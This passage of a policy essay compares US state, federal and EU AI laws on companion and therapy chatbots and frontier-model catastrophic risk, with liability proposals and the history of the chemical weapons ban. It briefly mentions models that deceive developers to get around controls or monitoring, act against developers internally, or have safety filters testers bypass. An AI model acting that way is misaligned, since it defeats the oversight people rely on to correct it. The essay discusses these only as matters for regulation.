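| GUARD Act (federal) | No companions | Prohibition | Passed committee April 2026 |
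| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut) | No companions foreseeably capable of listed harms | Conditional prohibition | Signed June 2026 |
| Adam's Law (California) | Risk assessment, time limits, reasonable measures, audits | Conditional obligation | Signed September 2026 |
| S9051B (New York) | No companions with listed features | Prohibition of features | Signed October 2026 |

### What the named victims explain

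The deaths clearly helped put chatbots on the agenda. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and votes were often close to unanimous. This matches the survey experiments in which a victim's story raised support for a bill.

But the same victims prompted every measure in the table. Newsom knew about the Raine case when he signed one bill and vetoed the other, and the law named after Adam Raine is the least like a ban of the four measures from 2026. Since the victims were the same in California and Connecticut, they cannot explain why the two states chose differently.

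The deaths may still have moved the whole range of options towards bans. In 2025 a governor could sign a modest disclosure law and veto a strict one. A year later, California's compromise included time limits and audits, and two other states had banned certain companions or features. But lawsuits and general alarm about AI also increased over the same period, so the change was not necessarily due to sympathy for particular children.

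Local politics probably matter too. California is home to OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, so its governor has more reason than Connecticut's to worry about driving them away. In New York, the attorney general's office helped write the bill, and Hochul signed it during a re-election campaign. Nobody has shown that these factors decided the outcome, however. The usefulness of chatbots explains less of the difference between states, because a chatbot is as useful to a teenager in Connecticut as to one in California, but it may help to explain why most states avoided a ban.

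### AI therapists

States also disagree about chatbots that offer therapy. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada restricted them heavily, while Utah let companies sell them under conditions.

Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, if the client consents, for some supporting tasks, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. Because no AI system can get a therapist's licence, this licensing rule works as a ban on AI therapists. Nevada forbids companies to claim that an AI system can provide mental health care, or to offer one programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it.

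Utah's law requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is not human. It restricts advertising within conversations and generally forbids companies to sell or share what users reveal about their health. A company gains a legal defence if it adopts and files a detailed safety policy. The policy must cover matters such as licensed therapists' involvement in developing the product.

Existing licensing law made bans on therapy chatbots easier to write. States have long punished people for practising therapy without a licence, and Illinois extended that rule to software. No similar law forbids a stranger to befriend a lonely teenager, which may be one reason why bans on companion chatbots have been rarer. But licensing law doesn't always lead to a ban, since Utah also licenses therapists and has not banned therapy chatbots.

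Professional lobbying may account for more of the difference. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported that state's bill. Therapists know what can go wrong in therapy, but they also benefit when the law keeps out a cheap competitor, much as Calabresi and Melamed warned. Utah's law grew out of the work of a state office that the legislature had created both to encourage AI and to regulate it. That office had already made an agreement with a company developing a chatbot for teenagers' mental health. The body that drafts a bill may therefore influence whether it bans a practice or sets conditions on it.

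Evidence of benefit explains little of the difference between the states' laws. The best early trial, of a chatbot called Therabot, appeared in late March 2025, after Utah's legislature had passed its bill and before Illinois and Nevada passed theirs. Researchers at Dartmouth College assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either to use Therabot or to wait. Among users with depression, symptoms of that condition fell by about half on average, considerably more than in the waiting group. The researchers had built Therabot for this purpose and watched its conversations for signs of danger, so the result does not show that an ordinary chatbot is a good therapist. The trial also did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. Even so, legislators who followed the evidence would have had more reason to allow supervised products in Illinois and Nevada than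 in Utah.

With only three states and at least four possible causes, several explanations fit equally well. Party control is another possible cause, since Democrats control the Illinois legislature and Republicans control Utah's, but Nevada's Democratic legislature needed a Republican governor's signature. Tobey and colleagues report that at least five more states have since passed laws on mental health chatbots, including Republican Tennessee and Democratic Vermont. Researchers could compare all eight states, but these would not be eight independent tests, because legislators copy each other's bills.

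The most widespread restriction, which is narrower than a ban on AI therapy, bars chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. Several companion chatbot laws include it, and Colorado's also covers dietitians and attorneys. Almost nobody defends false claims to hold a licence, the law already punishes people who make them, and officials can check transcripts for them.

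### The free-speech limit

A chatbot's output consists of words, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply "strict scrutiny". The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

This is hard to do even when the law protects children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court held that correlation was not enough. A few terrible cases might persuade every member of a Senate committee without being enough evidence for a court.

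States may keep children from some sexual material that adults have a right to see. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check their visitors' ages. Courts are therefore more likely to uphold rules against chatbots having sexual conversations with minors than rules against friendly ones.

Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. Character.AI argued that it is when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, but accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. This was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and because the case settled, no higher court reviewed it.

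Regulating therapy also raises a free-speech problem, because a state that licenses therapists is partly regulating what they say. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. It held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint. The ruling does not necessarily invalidate Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because the state could argue that its law applies whatever viewpoint the chatbot expresses. But Illinois can no longer assume that a court will treat talk therapy simply as professional conduct.

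These doctrines give legislators reasons to prefer other measures. Courts more readily accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine. Limits on session length, notifications and stored memories concern how the product works more than what it says. A right to sue for actual harm lets companies decide how to prevent that harm, though they can also raise free-speech defences in these lawsuits. Adam's Law relies heavily on all three kinds of measure, but its list of things a chatbot should not say to a child could still face a legal challenge.

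Constitutional caution explains only part of the pattern, however. Newsom's stated reason for the veto was that teenagers need access to AI, not that the bill was unconstitutional. Civil liberties groups criticised the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, but the committee approved it with no votes against. New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions directly restricts speech based on its content. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company challenging the law could make the same point, because courts also strike down speech restrictions that are too vague to follow.

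## Laws on catastrophic risk from the most capable models

Legislatures in California and New York voted to bar companies from releasing an AI model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but neither rule is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to remove the rule. Both states ended up with laws that require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

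The release rule was a conditional prohibition, much like the EU's rule on general image generators. It would have allowed a company to build and sell a very capable model if the remaining risk was reasonable.

### SB 1047 and the first veto

The California Legislature's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations at a cost of over $100 million. It barred developers from releasing such a model, or using it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure,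 or from a lightly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a model, the developer also had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It then had to test the model, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The release rule was milder than it sounds, because no official had to approve a model in advance and developers had up to 30 days after release to submit a signed statement of compliance. A developer that broke the rule would have paid a civil penalty only if it caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). But a court could have ordered the developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to sell the model. The rule's main effect would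 have been to give the attorney general grounds to go to court early.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did not mention the release rule. He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. But he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

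### What replaced it in California

At Newsom's request, a group of experts published a report in June 2025 that recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. That September he signed SB 53, which put much of this into law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called the law the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for selecting models by training compute, but SB 53 does the same, at the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Like SB 1047, it does not cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model. Newsom could reasonably answer that a crude threshold matters less when the law mostly requires documents. But the reasons in his veto message do not explain why SB 53 dropped the release rule, which he had not mentioned.

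SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those measures when deciding whether to release a model. The law "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

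The whistleblower rules apply to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that reporting such a matter contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). This protection matters more under a disclosure law than under a licensing system, because the state relies on the company's account of its models and employees are among the few people who can contradict it.

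### The same rule in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, nine months after Newsom's veto. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not allow a large developer to deploy a frontier model if the deployment posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except to develop or evaluate it.

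Governors of New York often sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Hochul used this power to propose replacing nearly the whole text with California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back some of what they had lost. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and got a new state office to oversee developers. They also got wording that requires a company's plan to explain how it will "handle" risks, rather than only how it "approaches" them, as in California. They did not get the release rule back. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls its removal perhaps the most significant change to the bill.

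Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that the amendments also removed a requirement for a yearly outside audit. But the bill that both houses passed contains no such requirement, so it probably came from an earlier draft.

Under the amended law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement with the state's financial regulator and paid a share of the new office's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners and addresses, not the model's safety, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator can also write further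 rules, a power that no California agency has under SB 53.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law of this kind, Illinois's SB 315, in July 2026. It largely copies the other two, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Auditors see unredacted documents and report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

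| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act as passed (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Threshold of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
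| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of the cost of training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million each | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

All three final laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's amended law covers somewhat smaller disasters than the original, since the threshold of harm fell from 100 people to just over 50, but its duties are lighter and its fines are 90% lower. SB 1047's maximum fines would have matched those in the original RAISE Act for a model that cost $100 million to train, and would have been ten times as high for a model that cost $1 billion. SB 53's maximum fine is less than a day's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. A company that breaks the EU's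 ban on undressing apps can be fined €35 million or more.

### Europe and Washington

The EU regulates the same risk through the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and by possible large-scale damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no minimum number of deaths.

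These obligations are conditional, but they come closer to a release rule than anything in the American laws. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It also lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a model's risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

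The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is nearly the rule that Newsom vetoed. The main differences are that each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can decline to sign, as Meta did.

The American federal government has relied on promises too. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google,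 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates would not be breaking the law. If the companies meet them, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires it, but they may have to choose the auditors before the standards are set.

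### The case for conditions

Supporters of conditions usually start with AI's benefits. SB 53's opening findings mention advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. He said governments had responded to each "not by banning the technology and not by taking a hands-off approach" but with safeguards (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

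This is a good argument against banning frontier models, but a weaker one against the release rule, which would have left most models on sale. Regulators keep individual cars and aircraft off the market when they fail safety tests, so Didech's comparison supports something closer to SB 1047 than to the law he sponsored.

Uncertainty about the risk is a better reason. No frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe of the size these laws describe, and estimates of the chance differ enormously. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that an earlier draft of SB 53 would make companies spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025)). An analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the opposing argument that if capabilities jump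 suddenly, a state that has waited for stronger evidence may be unprepared or may no longer be able to reduce the harm.

The release rule also depends on a judgment that there is no agreed way to make. A developer might find that its new model can guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, then add filters that its testers get past in one attempt out of 200. SB 1047 gave no number for deciding whether the remaining risk is unreasonable. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts were to consider the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how it compared with developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would not help much if every developer's filters failed equally often.

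Hochul made a related complaint in her approval memorandum, that the RAISE Act as drafted imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Courts routinely apply vague standards of reasonable care, but usually after an accident, when they can ask what the defendant should have done differently. Under the release rule, a judge might have had to decide before anything had gone wrong, with expert witnesses disagreeing about a hypothetical disaster.

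The EU banned image generators that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, even though that phrase is also vague. But an official can test an image generator by asking it for nude pictures and counting the results. To test whether a model would help a terrorist, researchers have to use substitutes, such as written questions or supervised laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, and then argue about how well these predict a real attack. Detecting a breach (the second half of the fifth explanation) is therefore harder than writing the rule.

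Competition between states and countries also worried the governors. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Chamber of Progress warned that SB 53 could push AI development to other states or abroad. But a company could not escape New York's law just by moving, because the law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state. The company would also have to give up its New York customers.

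Federal pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law, became a bigger concern after 2024. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order also provided for a litigation task force and restrictions on federal funding, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A state that expects a lawsuit has some reason to pass a milder law that matches another state's. The order cannot explain Newsom's veto, which came more than a year earlier. It may have influenced the New York talks, but Hochul did not give it as a reason in her memorandum, and she presented the law as a response to federal inaction.

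### What the companies asked for

The industry publicly fought the release rule and later accepted the laws without it. SB 1047 met "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues that opponents misdescribed the bill, including how confident a developer had to be that its model was safe and which developers were covered.

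Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that technology companies and other interested parties "aggressively asserted their views", and that this led New York's governor to temper the bill. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to write their own safety laws. After the signing, the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California.

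By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee that the company still preferred a federal law, but that Illinois, California and New York could together help create a national direction. Both companies were already subject to SB 53, so a similar law in another state adds little to their costs until the audits begin.

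They were also supporting duties they had largely taken on already. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, argued for it by calling the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Laws like this still have some effect, because a company can no longer quietly abandon the practice, and a less careful competitor has to adopt it.

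The industry was divided and sometimes lost. The Senate's record for SB 53 lists eight opponents, all business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. They opposed even a disclosure law, but Newsom signed it. TechNet also objected to the Illinois audit requirement, arguing that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, but the requirement stayed in.

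This history is hard to explain by public psychology alone. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act was prompted by a named victim or a disgusting product, yet both legislatures passed the release rule. The rule failed in each state when the bill reached the governor. Governors and legislators in the same state hear much the same news, so a difference in salience is unlikely to explain why. A governor has more reason to worry about losing employers and tax revenue, and a company that has failed to persuade a legislature can concentrate its lobbying on one person. The outcome therefore fits the explanation based on organised interests, but it also fits the possibility that governors' staff looked harder at how the rule would work. The public record is not enough to distinguish between the two.

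### Can a disclosure law stop a dangerous release?

Critics of the final laws say a company can obey them and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, made this point even about its audits. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own plan, so a company with a poor plan can pass the audit, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world".

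The developer in the earlier example has filters that fail once in 200 attempts. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to halt sales until the filters improved. SB 53 gives the attorney general no express power to stop the release. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment, and it may then release the model. If its own framework forbids releasing a model with that weakness, it can break the framework and risk a fine of up to $1 million, or change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

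A model can also do damage without a public release, for instance if someone steals it or it acts against its developer's wishes inside the company. The original release rules covered a company's own use of its models in ordinary work. The final laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and send the state a summary, by default every three months.

Developers sometimes hold back a model because they judge it too dangerous, even when no law requires them to. In 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous as a cyberweapon for public release. Didech alluded to this example when Pritzker signed the Illinois law. It gives less assurance about how a company with less money, closer competitors or a lower estimate of the danger would act.

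Supporters of disclosure reply that a stricter rule needs knowledge governments do not yet have. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and see which tests are becoming standard. Incident reports show which safeguards fail. After a few years, a legislature might be able to replace "unreasonable risk" with something a court could measure. Bores described SB 53 as "merely a first step", and later laws have added to it. New York shortened the deadline and gave a regulator the power to write rules, and Illinois added audits. Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and evaluate critical incidents.

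The final laws require developers to report less than the original bills would have. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have given developers 72 hours to report the theft of a frontier model if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. The same limit applies when a developer loses control of a model. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

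Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, because these are far more common than crashes. AI regulators who mostly receive reports after injuries will learn slowly about catastrophic harm, which everyone hopes will never happen. The public will see little of what they learn. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws specifies what finding would justify bringing back a release rule.

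### Why liability needs repair

Ordinary liability law still applies to AI developers in all three states. But as Shavell described, a company has no reason to worry about damages beyond what it can pay, which limits how well liability can deter catastrophic harm. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. No AI developer could pay for a pandemic of that size, and a developer's shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

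Plaintiffs would also have to show that the developer was responsible for what a criminal did with its model. The original RAISE Act would have counted a harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Each condition would be hard to prove if the attacker had also used textbooks, other software and years of training.

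SB 1047 was meant to strengthen liability. It would have let the attorney general sue for damages, including punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the cost of the harm. It would also have cancelled contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to customers. If a company had set up a subsidiary to avoid paying, courts could have made the affiliated companies pay too. These measures would have made more of a company's money available to victims, but they would not have covered damages beyond what the company could pay.

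In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a more ambitious fix. Because a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, Weil would have it collect them after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the developer has only $10 billion, it can expect to pay at most one ten-thousandth of that, or $1 million, so other people bear the remaining $99 million of the risk.

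Suppose the same release also has a one in 100 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind, costing $20 million. To make the developer take the missing $99 million into account, a court must add punitive damages of 100 times that amount, or $9.9 billion, when the smaller accident happens. The total is just under the developer's assets, so the threat works. If the smaller accident had only a one in 1,000 chance, the punitive damages would have to be $99 billion, and the developer would be judgment proof again. The method therefore depends on warning accidents being much more common than catastrophes.

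It also requires judges or juries to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 495 times the compensation. SB 1047 would have allowed a limited version of the idea by letting the state fine a developer for creating an imminent threat to public safety, even if nobody was hurt.

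Weil also supports compulsory insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for a riskier model. If no insurer will cover a model, the developer cannot legally release it, so compulsory insurance works somewhat like a licence that private companies grant. But insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Insurers can also go bankrupt, so every policy has a limit. US law requires the operators of nuclear power stations to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together would provide about $16 billion after an accident. It also caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount, so the public would bear any losses beyond that.

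Some proposals would reduce liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bill Cunningham introduced that February, would exempt a frontier developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that caused such harm through carelessness could then owe its victims nothing if it had published both documents.

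## Chemical weapons

Almost every country has promised never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Yet gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War, and artillery, which killed far more soldiers, is still legal. The AI laws described so far address the risk of mass death with conditions rather than a ban. The chemical weapons ban is absolute, but it depends on a large system of conditions for ordinary chemical companies.

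### From The Hague to Geneva

Governments banned gas shells before anyone had developed one. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, a group of mainly European states promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting.

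In April 1915, German troops at Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. Because cylinders are not shells, Germany could claim that it had complied with the literal wording of the declaration. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with howitzers. Both sides were soon using gas regularly.

Augustin Prentiss, an American chemical warfare officer, estimated in 1937 that gas had injured about 1.3 million people in the First World War, of whom about 91,000 died. Later historians have doubted his figure for Russia, which accounts for some 56,000 of those deaths. Even if Prentiss was right, gas caused about 1% of the nine to ten million military deaths. It was also less likely than other weapons to kill the people it injured. About 2% of American gas casualties died, compared with about a quarter of those wounded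 by other weapons.

After the war, experts at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 recommended a conditional rule that would let armies use gas but, as with high explosives, not against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode them and pushed through an absolute ban on first use. According to Price and Tannenwald, Hughes would have accepted the same limits that applied to other weapons if he had met stiff opposition. He met little, because delegates thought the ban repeated earlier promises and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare.

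The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using poisonous gases in war. Many countries joined on condition that they could still use gas against non-members and against anyone who used it first, so the Protocol effectively banned only first use. Countries could still make and stockpile gas. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

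### Why gas and not artillery

Richard Price, who wrote a book on what he calls the chemical weapons taboo, attributes the ban partly to luck. Delegates could present each new agreement as confirming an old one, which made it easier to reach, and the first agreement was a declaration that few people took seriously. This is a strong example of a legal precedent making a ban easier to pass.

The gas lobby also helped its opponents by accident. In the 1920s, American and British chemical manufacturers wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive peacetime budget cuts, so both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war. Campaigners against gas were making equally frightening claims, so almost nobody corrected the exaggerations, and the alarm led to new efforts to ban gas. This resembles the availability cascades that Kuran and Sunstein described, except that the lobby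 got the opposite of what it wanted.

The alarm over gas drew on older moral objections to poison. People associated poison with treachery and with the weak killing the strong. The law of war had long singled it out, and the 1899 conference banned poisoned weapons in a separate rule. Obeying such rules also became a mark of a "civilised" nation, which made gas harder to use in Europe but easier to excuse elsewhere. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, it argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas against Iran by telling critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

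Price and Tannenwald's best evidence for a taboo is how governments' justifications for using gas changed. Germany openly defended gas in 1915. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, Senator David Reed argued that the ban would force American soldiers to shoot and stab enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed. In the 1980s, Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it said it supported the general ban. But a government may deny using gas just to avoid sanctions or air strikes, so its statements are weak evidence of what restrained it.

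A second explanation is that gas was not very useful against a prepared army. It depends on the wind, it is awkward to transport, and troops can put on masks. Price and Tannenwald accept that gas was easier to defend against than the other new offensive weapons of its time, but they reject this explanation because military planners often judged gas useful. For example, Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, but the United States never used it there.

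Gas was sometimes useful, but it was still easy to give up. An army without artillery in 1925 would have been nearly helpless, while an army without gas would have lost an option it needed only occasionally. This limited usefulness can help explain why governments could accept a ban on gas. It doesn't explain why they wanted one, since armies abandon many mediocre weapons without a treaty.

The third explanation is fear of retaliation. Most historians of the Second World War think it helped keep gas off the battlefield, along with public revulsion, the Geneva Protocol and armies' lack of preparation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders believed that the Allies had them too. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies also refrained from using gas in wars where the other side could not have retaliated with it, such as the Spanish Civil War and the Korean War. They also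 cite Vietnam, a weaker example because American forces used tear gas and herbicides there and argued that the Protocol did not cover them. Finally, they ask why fear of retaliation stopped gas attacks but not the firebombing of cities.

All three explanations predict the pattern of victims in later gas attacks, so that pattern does not settle which is right. Italy used gas on Ethiopians, Iraq on Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens, and Syria's government on rebel-held areas. These victims mostly had little protection and little or no gas of their own, and their attackers could treat them as outside the norms of civilised warfare.

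Fear of retaliation explains the 1993 treaty less well than it explains restraint in wartime. A country that relies on threatening to retaliate with gas needs to keep some, but the treaty requires members to destroy all of it. By then the United States had other ways to threaten an attacker, and Congress had ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its ageing stockpile. This fits the view that gas had become dispensable, at least for a country with nuclear weapons and a large air force.

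Thomas Schelling suggested another advantage of a complete ban. If two armies agree to use no gas, each can tell at once whether the other has kept the agreement. If they agree to use only some, they have to settle how much, where and against whom, possibly while fighting and without being able to talk. This is a good argument against the rule that the Washington experts proposed. But a ban on shells would have been equally clear, so clarity cannot explain why governments chose to ban gas.

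The public also reacts differently to gas deaths than to deaths from other weapons. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) gives the example of Syria, where a gas attack in August 2013 moved the United States and others to act after more than 100,000 casualties from other weapons had not. In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price says that people got used to pictures of bombed civilians but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. However, nobody measured disgust in 1899 or 1925, and by 2013 the ban was itself a reason to find gas shocking, so these reactions don't establish that disgust led to the ban.

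### The chemical industry and the 1993 treaty

American chemical companies helped block US ratification of the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but their successors supported the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. By then few companies made money from chemical weapons, and West German firms had been disgraced for selling Iraq equipment it used to produce them. Trade associations advised the negotiators on how inspectors could check a plant without learning its commercial secrets.

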